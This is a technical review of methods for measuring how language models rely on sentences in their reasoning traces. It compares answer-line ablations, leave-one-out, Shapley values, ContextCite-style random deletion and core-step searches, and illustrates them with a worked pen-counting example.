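
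## Separating the evidence from the stated answer

S7 of the pen trace, "That leaves 48 − 6 = 42", contains both a deduction and the answer. If deleting S7 moves the model away from 42, the model may have needed the subtraction, or it may have been copying the number. The model may also copy 42 from S8, which states the answer. Deleting S5 or S7 will then change little, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model cannot use those deductions.

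Published results seem to conflict on how much models copy the stated answer. Garcia found that small models often repeat the answer stated at the end of a trace even when the reasoning contradicts it. In two other sets of experiments, removing the answer statement made almost no difference.

### Corrupting one third of the trace at a time

Garcia took correct traces for GSM8K problems, divided each into thirds and corrupted one third at a time. A program swapped the arithmetic operators, added one to each number and exchanged words such as "plus" and "minus". In the pen trace, S7 and S8 would become "That leaves 49 + 7 = 43" and "The answer is 43". Garcia then ran the same test on traces without their answer lines. Qwen 2.5-3B reached the following accuracies:

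| Part corrupted | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Last third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

Without the answer line, corrupting the middle third of the reasoning has the largest effect, and corrupting the last third lowers the score by 4 points instead of 76. The first column of results, which includes the answer line, would on its own suggest that the model relies only on the last steps.

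For the 76-point drop, Garcia reports a sample of 300 problems in a figure caption and the discussion, but 100 in the detailed results. The sample was more likely 100, because the accuracies exactly match those of the 100-problem set and Garcia reports no separate accuracies for 300. The drop is clear either way (95% confidence interval 67 to 84 points). But the results without the answer line come from 300 problems, so the two columns may not cover the same cases.

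The size of the contrast also depends on what the last third contains. Some of these traces have only four or five steps, so their last third may be little more than the answer line. Once a neutral sentence replaces that line, the program has almost nothing left to corrupt. The small 4-point drop therefore does not show that an error in the final calculation would have no effect on the model's answer.

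The contrast is similar in other models. For Qwen 2.5-14B, corrupting the last third lowered its score by 17 points with the answer line and by 2 without it. On competition mathematics, the same corruption lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 69% to 6% with the answer, but only from 54% to 51% without it.

The result for Qwen 2.5-7B is harder to interpret, because replacing the answer line lowered the model's accuracy before any corruption. Garcia therefore looked at the 76 of 300 problems that the model got right both with and without the line. On these, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97.4 points with the line and by 10.5 points without it. This selection leaves out 121 problems that the model got right only with the line, so it favours cases where the remaining reasoning was enough. Garcia therefore treats this result as secondary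 evidence.

In the 60 synthetic problems from Garcia's question-only control, the traces define the important quantities early and do not repeat the answer at the end. Corrupting the first third had the largest effect, taking Phi-3-mini from 80.0% to 3.3%, while corrupting the last third took it only to 70.0%. Garcia concludes that models are sensitive wherever the trace states the answer, but this does not fit these traces well, since their first third holds the quantities and not the answer. A simpler explanation is that the model uses the evidence when there is no answer to copy.

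### Crossing the reasoning with the answer line

Corrupting the last third changes both the reasoning and the answer line. To separate their effects, Garcia paired correct and corrupted reasoning with correct and wrong answer lines. The table gives accuracies from 300 problems per combination for Qwen 2.5-3B and 150 for Qwen3-8B.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
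| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The answer line has a larger effect than the reasoning. Qwen 2.5-3B got 95% right when the answer line was correct, even if the reasoning was wrong. When the reasoning was correct but the answer line was wrong, it got 40% right and gave the stated wrong answer in 56% of cases.

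Garcia says that reasoning quality changes accuracy by only about 1 to 5 points. That is true when the answer line is correct, but accuracy is then already close to 100%, so good reasoning has little room to raise it. When the answer line is wrong, correct reasoning raises accuracy by 38 points for Qwen 2.5-3B and 31 points for Qwen3-8B. These models use the reasoning as well as the answer line, and a test that always leaves a correct answer in place will miss most of the reasoning's influence.

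### Following a wrong answer

The combination of correct reasoning and a wrong answer line is the most direct test of copying, and Garcia ran it on more models:

| Model | Problems | Accuracy, correct answer line | Accuracy, wrong answer line | Followed the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 500 | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 200 | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 500 | 100% | 2% | 98% |
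| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 100 | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 200 | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 100 | 96% | 94% | 1% |

The 100% figure for Qwen 2.5-7B includes answers that matched the wrong answer except for the sign, which this model often reversed. If the sign has to match, the model followed the wrong answer in 30% of cases, though its accuracy was 0% under either rule. Garcia also gave this model a stronger version of the wrong-answer line than Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5-32B received.

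On the version that Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5-32B received, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer in 59% of cases, Qwen 2.5-14B in 6% and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. Larger Qwen 2.5 models are thus much less likely to follow a wrong answer line. But size alone does not predict how often a model will do so, since the three 14-billion-parameter models range from 6% to 48%, though this is partly because Qwen3-14B was tested with the stronger version.

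Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, does not seem to cause the copying. Without it, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer in 90% of cases, compared with 59% for the tuned version on the same problems. Copying also does not depend on who wrote the trace. When Qwen 2.5-3B read 147 of its own correct traces, each with a wrong answer line added at the end, it followed the wrong answer in 69% of cases, not significantly different from 63%.

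How often a model follows a wrong answer depends heavily on where that answer appears. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in 59% of cases when it came at the end of the trace, but in only 2% when it came in a header before the question. In another test with 500 problems, the rates were 5% at the beginning of the trace, 1% in the middle and 39% at the end.

Garcia then replaced the wrong answer at the end with a neutral sentence, and the model gave the wrong answer in none of 100 cases. A rate close to zero is expected, because a model cannot follow an answer that the trace does not state. Garcia concludes that the content of the last sentence matters and not its position, but together the results suggest that the sentence has to state an answer and also come near the end.

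Garcia limits the conclusions to traces with explicit answer lines and to open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Garcia also notes that the experiments used only one kind of corruption. The results do not explain why models follow the answer line. They may be completing a familiar format or giving the most weight to the most recent answer in the context.

### Where removing the answer changed little

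*What Makes Chain-of-Thought Work at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) also studies how models use finished reasoning. One model wrote the reasoning, then the same model or another one received it as fixed text and answered the question. Wang and Wei used models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o families, and later added Gemma 4. The tasks included MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), medical exam questions, LogiQA logic puzzles, and mathematics problems without answer options.

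A program found and deleted sentences that declare the answer, such as "therefore the answer is C". On the multiple-choice tasks, these sentences were about 3 to 11% of the tokens. Deleting them caused little or no measurable loss of accuracy in any combination of models and tasks, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Cutting progressively more text from the end lowered accuracy gradually, whereas a model that depended on the last line would have lost most of its accuracy at the first cut.

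A trace can also state the answer outside a declaration, so Wang and Wei deleted every occurrence of the correct value, including those inside equations. Accuracy dropped moderately and consistently, but most of the benefit of the reasoning remained. When they instead replaced the correct value with another option's value throughout the trace, accuracy fell further, but the models rarely chose that other option. Copying the stated answer explains some, but not most, of the benefit in these experiments.

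Wang and Wei then shuffled the reasoning to see how much of its structure the models need. In some versions, they kept neighbouring words together in blocks of two or three and shuffled the blocks. The table shows Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy when given reasoning from a stronger model, Qwen3.5-35B.

| Reasoning supplied | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| All words in random order | 69.6% | 36.8% |
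| Blocks of two words in random order | 75.9% | 49.5% |
| Blocks of three words in random order | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Original | 84.2% | 72.3% |

Sentence order hardly matters, which agrees with the mathematics results Chen and colleagues got by shuffling lines. Even words in random order help. Wang and Wei attribute this to local co-occurrence activation, in which relevant words activate related knowledge, neighbouring words add most of the remaining benefit, and the order of the whole argument adds very little.

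The explanation fits the sentence shuffling well, but shuffled words from a worked solution may help partly because they include its answer. If someone shuffled the words of the pen trace after deleting S8, the text would still contain 42, and a model could recognise it as a likely answer, especially if it were one of the options. Relevant vocabulary is not enough by itself, since Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave no benefit on average. The order within sentences also matters more on MATH-Hard, where three-word blocks still left the model 15 points below its accuracy with the original text.

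Fan and colleagues removed the answer statement from traces that supported the prior answer. This moved the answer margin towards the current answer by an average of 0.074, barely more than the 0.059 from removing unmarked sentences as a control and far less than the 2.069 from removing the evidence. The effect ranged from −0.029 for Kimi-VL-A3B Instruct to +0.237 for both versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, but even the largest shift was small compared with the effect of removing the evidence in the same model.

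Deleting the evidence also tests whether the models copy the stated answer, because the deletion left that statement in the trace. Without the evidence, the models gave the prior answer far less often, so the statement alone was usually not enough to sustain it.

### Can both sets of results be right?

Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish deleting a correct answer from adding a wrong one. Garcia's corruption does both, changing "The answer is 42" to "The answer is 43". Over 1,000 problems, Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy was 1.1% with the last third of the trace corrupted, compared with 10% when given only the question. Losing the end of the trace should not make the model less accurate than having no trace, so the inserted wrong answer must have caused the extra errors.

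When the answer line was deleted, the same model still got 99% of the numbers right, ignoring sign errors, as the earlier comparison of placeholders showed. A model can therefore follow a wrong answer line over reasoning that contradicts it, yet still reach the right answer from that reasoning when the line is gone.

Model size explains part of the rest. Qwen 2.5-14B appears in both text studies. In Garcia's experiments, its accuracy was 93% with the answer line and 90% when a neutral sentence replaced that line. With only 100 problems, that difference could be noise. The result is consistent with the small effects that Wang and Wei report. Qwen 2.5-32B got all 100 problems right without the answer line.

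The evidence for the smallest models is mixed. Qwen 2.5-3B got 96% right without the answer line in one of Garcia's experiments and 58% in another, which used different problems. Garcia does not explain the difference. A model of this size may not always be able to do without the line.

Removing the answer statement moved the margin by 0.057 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and by 0.045 for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL-32B, so model size does not explain the small effect that Fan and colleagues found. But their models also had the current image, and the sentence about checking the figure again came after the answer statement. Garcia's header test showed that a stated answer loses much of its influence when it is not at the end, so that sentence may have already weakened the answer statement's influence.

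The type of task can matter because it affects how much of the answer the other sentences contain. The answers to Garcia's 150 commonsense questions were words or phrases such as "grateful" or "the fire grows". Corrupting the last step, which gave the answer, lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 53 points, not much more than deleting it did, and corrupting the step before it had no effect. The earlier steps may not have contained enough information to determine the exact phrase. In a multiple-choice task, the question lists the possible answers, so the model only has to identify which one the reasoning supports.

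In mathematical traces, the answer often also appears outside the answer statement. Deleting S8 from the pen trace leaves S7 as the last sentence, and S7 ends in "= 42". A model that looks for a number near the end may do almost as well with S7 as with S8. Removing the answer statement had little effect in Fan and colleagues' experiments, but the model could still have copied the answer from other sentences.

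In one of their examples, Qwen3.5-9B had correctly switched to the current answer. The model still gave that answer when the researchers masked only the final answer in its response, but it stopped doing so when they masked every mention of the answer. Removing only the last line may therefore not be enough, although this is a single case and masking every mention also damages more of the text.

Fan and colleagues' evidence deletion has a related problem. In the pen trace, it would remove S7 along with its 42, so part of the shift of 2.069 could come from losing that number rather than the deduction. Wang and Wei's experiments suggest that this is probably not the largest part, because most of the benefit of the reasoning remained after they deleted every occurrence of the correct value. But they measured accuracy on traces that agreed with the question, so their result does not directly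 show what would happen when the trace and the question conflict.

### Testing evidence without the answer

A test of the evidence should begin by finding and removing every occurrence of the answer. In the pen trace, this means deleting S8 and shortening S7 to "That leaves 48 − 6." The model still has the rest of the calculation but has to do the last subtraction itself. Searching for "42" is not enough in general, because the answer may also appear as a fraction, a word or an option letter.

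Sometimes the answer is also an intermediate value. If the correct answer were 12, deleting every 12 would also remove the number of pens in each box. It helps to compare deleting the answer with deleting another number that occurs equally often. In the pen trace, 42 and 48 each occur twice. If deleting either number changes the margin by the same amount, damage to the calculations may explain the change better than the loss of the answer.

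Next, the researcher can delete the evidence, the answer statement, both or neither. Garcia varied the same two parts but corrupted them; deleting them avoids adding a new wrong answer. The margins below are invented, and negative values favour the prior answer, 42. In all four versions, the evidence no longer contains the number 42.

| | Answer statement kept | Answer statement deleted |
|---|---|---|
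| Evidence kept | −3.0 | −2.9 |
| Evidence deleted | −0.9 | +0.6 |

Deleting the answer statement moves the margin by only 0.1 when the evidence is in place, but by 1.5 when the evidence has been deleted. The evidence is strong enough to support 42 without the answer statement, so a test that always kept the evidence would make the statement seem to have no effect. Fan and colleagues' average of 0.074 was measured with the evidence in place. They report no average for deleting both, so the answer statement may matter more once the evidence is gone.

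The evidence also has two effects in this example, 2.1 with the answer statement and 3.5 without it. The second better estimates what the evidence does when the model has no stated answer to copy. A large gap between them suggests that the answer statement partly compensated for the missing evidence.

Finally, the edit should cover all parts of the trace. Garcia recommends testing the first, middle and last thirds separately and recording where the answer appears. The researcher can run this test with and without the answer in the trace. If the last third matters most only when it contains the answer, the ranking from the run with the answer mostly reflects where the answer was. It is best to divide the remaining sentences into thirds again after removing the answer, because the old last third of a short trace may be nearly empty.

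## Narrowing from a group of sentences to single ones

Deleting every evidence-bearing sentence can show that the group supports the prior answer, but not whether all five sentences in the pen trace contribute or only S5 does. To find out, researchers can delete part of the group, delete one sentence at a time, or search for a small set that is enough by itself to support the answer. This is difficult mainly because a sentence's effect depends on which other sentences are still in the trace.

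### Removing a growing share of the evidence

Fan and colleagues deleted a growing fraction of the evidence in each trace, following their cue-based ranking of the marked sentences, and recorded the share of cases whose answer margin favoured the current answer. This share rose monotonically in all 16 models as the fraction went from 0 to 100%.

The model therefore prefers the prior answer more often when a trace keeps more of the outdated evidence. But a smooth curve over many traces reveals little about how much each sentence matters within one trace. Suppose 100 traces have five evidence sentences each, and in every trace the model's preference for the prior answer depends on just one of them. If that sentence is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking, deleting the top-ranked sentence changes the answer in about 20 traces, deleting the top two changes it in about 40, and deleting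 all five changes it in all 100.

Suppose instead that all five sentences matter equally and each deletion moves the margin by 0.5. If the original margins are spread evenly between −2.5 and 0, the deletions again flip 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 traces. The two curves are identical, although each trace in the first set has a single decisive sentence and those in the second set have none.

Plotting each trace's margin separately would distinguish these cases, because the margin would jump once in the first set and climb in equal steps in the second. But even a jump is hard to interpret. If we delete sentences from the top of the ranking down, we delete S5 first in the pen trace and S7 second. A jump at S7 then shows what S7 adds once S5 is gone, which may be far more than it adds to the intact trace.

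### Leaving out one sentence at a time

In leave-one-out, the researcher deletes one sentence, records the change, puts the sentence back and moves on to the next. For a trace T and a sentence sᵢ, the effect on the answer margin is

leave-one-out effect of sᵢ = m(T without sᵢ) − m(T)

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, use the same idea but measure the log-probability of the model's original response instead of the margin. They call it perhaps the simplest and most interpretable notion of importance. It takes one run for the intact text and one for each sentence.

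Leave-one-out ablation fails when the reasoning trace is redundant. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* reports that intervening on a single step often has no measurable effect, so its experiments delete groups of steps.

For example, suppose a researcher has already deleted S7 and S8 from the pen trace, so that no sentence states the answer. The outdated figure of 4 boxes is still in S2, "There are 4 boxes", and in S5, "So there are 4 × 12 = 48 pens". The shifts below towards the current answer are invented.

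| Deleted | Shift in the margin |
|---|---|
| S2 | 0.1 |
| S5 | 0.2 |
| S2 and S5 | 1.5 |

Leave-one-out would report that neither sentence matters much. Yet deleting both has a large effect, because each sentence can stand in for the other. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects leave unexplained:

interaction = 1.5 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.2

A positive interaction like this one is a sign of redundancy. A negative interaction means that the sentences support the answer mainly in combination, so deleting either one has most of the effect of deleting both.

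Testing every pair takes a lot of compute, since a trace of 144 sentences, the average in Bogdan and colleagues' data, has 10,296 pairs. A researcher could instead test only pairs that share a figure, such as S2 and S5, and fix that rule before seeing any results. This approach would miss redundancy among three or more sentences, where deleting any two still leaves a copy.

### Dividing the joint effect

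Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint effect among the sentences that produce it. Deleting the sentences one by one shows how much each deletion further shifts the model's answer. A sentence's Shapley value is the average of the extra shift it causes over every possible deletion order.

Two sentences have only two orders:

| Order | Credit to S2 | Credit to S5 |
|---|---|---|
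| S2, then S5 | 0.1 | 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 |
| S5, then S2 | 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Each sentence's share is its own effect plus half of the interaction, and the shares add up to the whole effect of 1.5. This corrects the impression from leave-one-out that S2 and S5 hardly matter.

But no deletion in the example moves the margin by 0.7. Deleting S2 moves it by 0.1 if S5 is present and by 1.3 if S5 is gone. The share is an average of these two effects, and very different situations can have the same average:

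| Situation | S2 deleted | S5 deleted | Both deleted | Interaction | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sentence is nearly enough | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | +1.2 | 0.7 and 0.8 |
| The effects simply add up | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.7 and 0.8 |
| The model needs both sentences | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | −1.2 | 0.7 and 0.8 |

The shares alone are not enough to tell which of these is true. It is more informative to report the separate and joint effects, adding the shares if a single number per sentence is useful.

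The shares also depend on which sentences the researcher includes in the calculation. If the trace contained a second copy of S2 and the researcher included it, the two copies would get equal shares, even though the second copy added no information. An exact calculation needs the margin for every combination of present and deleted sentences, which means 4 combinations for two sentences, 32 for five and more than a million for 20.

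### Removing a set and keeping only that set

Besides deleting certain sentences to see what changes, a researcher can delete everything else to test whether those sentences are enough. *ERASER*, a collection of language datasets with human-marked evidence, used both tests to score explanations of a model's predictions. Let p(x) be the probability the model assigns to its predicted label when it reads the full text x, and let r be the evidence being tested.

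comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is high if removing the evidence lowers the model's confidence. Sufficiency is close to 0 if the model's confidence is the same with the evidence alone as with the full text, so a low score is good despite the name.

The figures below are invented values of the two measures for the pen trace, again without S7 and S8. The model gives 42 a probability of 0.90 when it reads the remaining trace. "Alone" means the model still reads the question but not the rest of the trace.

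| Set | Probability of 42 without it | Probability of 42 with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| S5 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| S2 and S5 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

S5 alone is almost enough for the model to produce 42, but removing it has little effect, which suggests that other sentences offer the same support. Someone who ran only the removal test would dismiss S5, while the keep-only test alone might lead them to call it the basis of the answer.

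Keeping only a few sentences can leave a trace unlike anything the model would normally write, such as "So there are 4 × 12 = 48 pens" on its own. If the model then fails to reach its original answer, the cause may be the strange text rather than missing evidence. A success is easier to interpret, provided that the kept sentences don't state the answer.

### Estimating the effects from random deletions

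Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, estimate the importance of every sentence without deleting each one separately. Their method has four steps:

1. Delete a random subset of the sentences, with each sentence having a 50% chance of staying.
2. Have the model read what is left, and record the probability p of its original response.
3. Repeat this many times and convert each probability to log[p / (1 − p)], which has no upper or lower limit and therefore suits a linear fit better.
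4. Fit a linear model that predicts this value from which sentences were present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly 0. Without a restriction like this, the researcher would need at least as many deletions as sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. There, 32 random deletions were enough for a good fit, while leave-one-out would have taken 99 runs.

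The saving depends on two assumptions. One is that only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this by counting the sentences whose removal changed the probability of the response by a factor of at least 2, and usually found few. However, they removed only one sentence at a time, so their count would miss S2 and S5 in the pen example. A low count could mean that few sentences matter or that many repeat each other.

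The other assumption is that effects roughly add up. They did in the Antarctica example, where two sentences were mainly responsible and deleting both had about the same effect as the sum of the separate deletions. In the pen example they do not. An ordinary linear fit to the four combinations of S2 and S5 gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.8, the same as the Shapley shares, but its predictions are all wrong by 0.3:

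| Deleted | Actual shift | Shift predicted by the linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.3 |
| S2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| S5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate their scores partly by rank correlation, which measures how well the predictions order the deletions. Here the order is perfect, so rank correlation would not reveal the interaction. They also report the size of the errors on deletions not used in the fit, which would be a better sign of the interaction.

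Random deletion works for two redundant sentences because it often removes both, but it works much less well for many. If ten sentences all contain the figure 4, deleting a random half of the trace will remove all ten only about once in 1,024 attempts. The chance of this happening at least once in 32 deletions is about 3%. Deleting more than half of the sentences each time would help, but the remaining text would be less coherent.

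Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on Wikipedia articles, news articles and sets of documents. They did not test it on reasoning traces, where redundancy is probably more common because each step tends to repeat figures from earlier ones. However, Li, Shi and Li found in earlier experiments that models answer almost as well when a random half of their steps is removed, so half a trace may still be informative.

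### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel kept leave-one-out as the target and looked for faster ways to compute it. The cost matters because it grows with the square of the trace's length: a trace with twice as many sentences needs twice as many runs, and each run is twice as long. They combined several shortcuts:

- **Cached states.** When the researcher deletes the tenth sentence, the first nine are unchanged, so the model can reuse its cached states for them. This halves the work and, apart from rounding errors, gives the same result.
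- **Groups.** The researcher deletes whole paragraphs first, keeps the paragraphs with the largest effects, and tests single sentences only within those.
- **A smaller model.** A model from the same family reads the shortened texts and scores the large model's response.
- **Pruning.** The small model discards the sentences that seem least important, and the large model tests the rest.

The table gives rough estimates of the compute needed for a trace of 144 sentences of equal length. The estimates cover only the trace, and one unit is the compute a 70-billion-parameter model needs to process it once. The last row assumes that 32 random deletions would be enough, as in the Antarctica example.

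| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 144 |
| Leave-one-out with cached states | 73 |
| 12 groups of 12 sentences, then the sentences of the top two groups | 16 |
| Leave-one-out with an 8-billion-parameter model | 16 |
| 32 random deletions of half the sentences | 16 |

Researchers can combine the shortcuts, and Liu and colleagues report speedups of more than 300 times. They measured accuracy by checking whether the fast versions found the sentences with unusually high leave-one-out scores. A fast version that passes this test shares the weakness of leave-one-out because it is meant to reproduce the same scores, including the misleading 0.1 and 0.2 in the pen example.

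Grouping also requires the effect of deleting a paragraph to be close to the sum of the effects of deleting each of its sentences. On HotpotQA, where the text consists of separate documents, the correlation between the paragraph effect and this sum was 0.97. In a trace with S2 and S5 in different paragraphs, both paragraphs could look unimportant, and the search would discard them before testing any of their sentences. If S2 and S5 were in the same paragraph, the researcher would at least notice that deleting the paragraph has an effect of 1.5, while deleting the sentences individually has effects of only 0.1 and 0.2.

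The smaller model is a reasonable substitute only if it uses the text in the same way as the larger one. Liu and colleagues found high correlations between models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and one of 70 billion on HotpotQA. But Garcia found that Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer line far more often than Qwen 2.5-32B did, so using the 7B model as the substitute would greatly overestimate how important the answer line is to the 32B model.

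This problem may be smaller for other sentences. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* trained small networks to predict from a model's activations whether a step was removable. One model's activations predicted which steps were removable for a second model about as well as the second model's own activations did. The researchers had deleted the steps that state the answer, so it seems sensible to do the same before substituting a smaller model.

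Liu and colleagues tested their shortcuts on questions about documents, not on reasoning traces.

### How few runs are enough?

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) point out that methods like these have no formal guarantee of accuracy. They ask how many runs any method needs to estimate every leave-one-out effect to within a chosen error ε.

Their approach treats deletion as a matter of degree. Each piece of text gets a number wᵢ between 0, for fully present, and 1, for fully suppressed. Let φ(w) be the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer. Near the intact text, it can be written as a Taylor series:

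φ(w) = φ(0) + terms in one wᵢ + terms in products of two + terms in products of three + …

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients when training a network, gives all the terms in a single wᵢ at once. These terms describe the effect of suppressing a sentence slightly, which may differ a lot from the effect of suppressing it completely. The algorithm therefore also estimates the higher terms by measuring how the gradient changes in random directions. It then directly measures the effect of suppressing the few sentences whose estimates are least reliable.

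The guarantee requires φ to be stable, meaning that the higher terms shrink fast enough. If T⁽ʳ⁾ holds the coefficients of the terms of degree r, then for every B > 0 its size must satisfy

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

where α(B) does not grow with the length of the text. If this holds, the number of calls to the model is at most proportional to

min{n, √log(1/ε) / ε}

for n pieces of text, and the estimates are accurate with a probability of 99%. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do better than this by more than a constant factor.

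Beyond a certain length, the number of calls no longer depends on n, which is useful for very long texts but may not save any calls on a single trace. If we set the unknown constant to 1, an error of 0.1 takes about 15 calls, but an error of 0.01 takes about 215, more than the 144 runs of ordinary leave-one-out. Each call also takes more compute than a normal run because it calculates derivatives.

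Liaw and colleagues suppress text by gradually masking attention to it, so the effects they measure may differ from those of deleting the words. They tested the algorithm on a small retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B, where the coefficients shrank in a way consistent with stability. It is not yet known whether reasoning traces are stable in this sense. The algorithm again estimates leave-one-out effects, so even a perfect estimate would not reveal redundancy.

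### Searching backwards from the answer

Some searches start from the structure of a reasoning trace. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, wanted to find the sentences most relevant to an answer in traces where small models answer questions about a document. Their search works backwards:

1. Mask each sentence in turn and record how much the perplexity of the answer and of every later sentence rises.
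2. Find the sentence whose removal raises the perplexity of the answer most.
3. Find the earlier sentence whose removal raises the perplexity of that sentence most.
4. Repeat until the search reaches the document.

For the original question, with 4 boxes, the search might go from the answer to S8, then to S7, S5 and S2. The search takes about as much compute as ordinary leave-one-out, because a single run with one sentence masked gives the perplexities of everything after that sentence. Unlike leave-one-out, it can find a sentence that affects the answer only through a later sentence.

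The search follows only one link at each step. S5 depends on both the number of boxes in S2 and the number of pens in S3, but the path can include only one of them. Redundancy can also mislead the search. S7 and S8 both give 42, so masking either may barely change the perplexity of the answer. Masking an unrelated sentence could then cause the largest increase, and the rest of the path would start from that sentence.

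Nie and colleagues used the paths to study unfaithful reasoning, which they define as statements the document does not support. A language model judged every sentence in traces on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with no unfaithful sentence | 6.00% | 28.35% |
| Traces with no unfaithful sentence on the path | 39.11% | 52.93% |
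| Faithful answers | 67.40% | 92.00% |

They conclude that even the most relevant reasoning is less faithful than the answers. The comparison is uneven because a path counts as faithful only if every sentence on it is faithful, whereas an answer is judged once. For the same reason, the rise from 6.00% to 39.11% does not show that the search picked better or more important sentences. If each sentence independently had a 90% chance of being faithful, 5.8% of 27-sentence traces would be entirely faithful, compared with 38.7% of nine-sentence paths, even if those nine were chosen at random.

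A random path of the same length would be a useful control. It would also help to compare the effect on the answer of deleting the path with that of deleting a matched set of other sentences. Nie and colleagues describe neither test, so their paths are best treated as candidates for ablation.

### Searching for a set that is enough

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* looks for a core, a small set of steps that still leads the model to the correct answer. The traces come from five models and two sets of mathematics problems, HARP and MATH-500.

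The researchers first selected traces the model needed, meaning it failed in at least four of five attempts without them. They then deleted every step that stated the answer or was enough by itself to produce it, and dropped traces that no longer led to the correct answer. These steps left 726 of 2,169 correct HARP traces for the smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and 2,430 of 3,578 for gpt-oss-20b. The results therefore apply to traces whose support for the answer does not depend on one decisive sentence.

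Next, they cut each trace at the earliest point where the remaining text was enough for the correct answer, which removed later rechecking. The search itself has two stages:

1. Estimate how strongly each step influences each later one, using gradients, and discard the steps with little direct or indirect influence on the end of the trace.
2. Try to delete the remaining steps one at a time, starting with the least influential. Keep a deletion if the shortened trace still passes the tests of correctness and plausibility, and otherwise put the step back and try it again later. Stop when no further step can go.

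For the correctness test, the model had to answer immediately after a phrase such as "So the answer is", which prevented it from regenerating the missing steps first.

To see how much the gradients helped, the researchers also ran the search with the steps ranked by another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, and with the steps in random order. The table gives the average core size on HARP, as a percentage of the steps in the cut trace.

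| Model | Ranked by gradients | Random order | Ranked by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 23.0% | 26.2% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26.4% | 29.7% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.0% | 29.2% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 28.1% | 32.1% | 40.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 26.3% | 24.1% | 35.3% |

For gpt-oss-20b, a typical trace of about 96 steps shrinks to 62 after the cut and then to a core of roughly 14. The gradient ranking gives the smallest core in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, although the paper says it does so consistently. The exception is OLMo-3 on HARP, where random order gives a smaller core.

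Random order comes within about four percentage points of gradient order in every case. Much of the reduction must therefore come from the redundancy of the traces and the repeated testing, and less from knowing in advance which steps matter. Gemini's ranking did worse than random order in all ten combinations, so a plausible judgement about which steps the argument depends on cannot replace testing those steps by deleting them.

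Removing any step from a finished core makes it fail at least one of the tests. Deleting one step from a full trace, by contrast, often changes nothing, because the full trace still contains steps that can take its place, which the search has deleted from the core. In the pen example, a search that tries deleting S2 first will remove it and keep S5, while a search that starts with S5 may do the opposite. A step in the core is therefore important given that the other steps are gone, but a deleted step may have supported the answer equally well.

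A core is also not completely arbitrary. When the researchers retrained their small networks on labels from the random-order search, the networks still classified between 74.9% and 82.6% of the steps correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Something about a step other than its place in the search order evidently affects whether it can be removed.

It is hard to tell from a step's wording what makes it core. The core steps from gpt-oss-20b include "Let's compute vectors", which contains no result, while the removable ones include "13/9 = 52/36", which the keyword rules would mark as evidence because of its numbers. When Gemini read the full trace and judged whether single steps were removable, it was right at most about 60% of the time. The researchers also tried to sort the core steps by function, but the results were inconclusive.

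## Comparing ablation with regenerated reasoning

All the edits described so far leave the rest of the trace as the model wrote it. If S4 of the pen trace, "Multiply first, then subtract", is deleted, the trace still contains later steps that the model may have written because of S4. Resampling has the model rewrite those steps as well, so it also captures S4's indirect influence on the answer.

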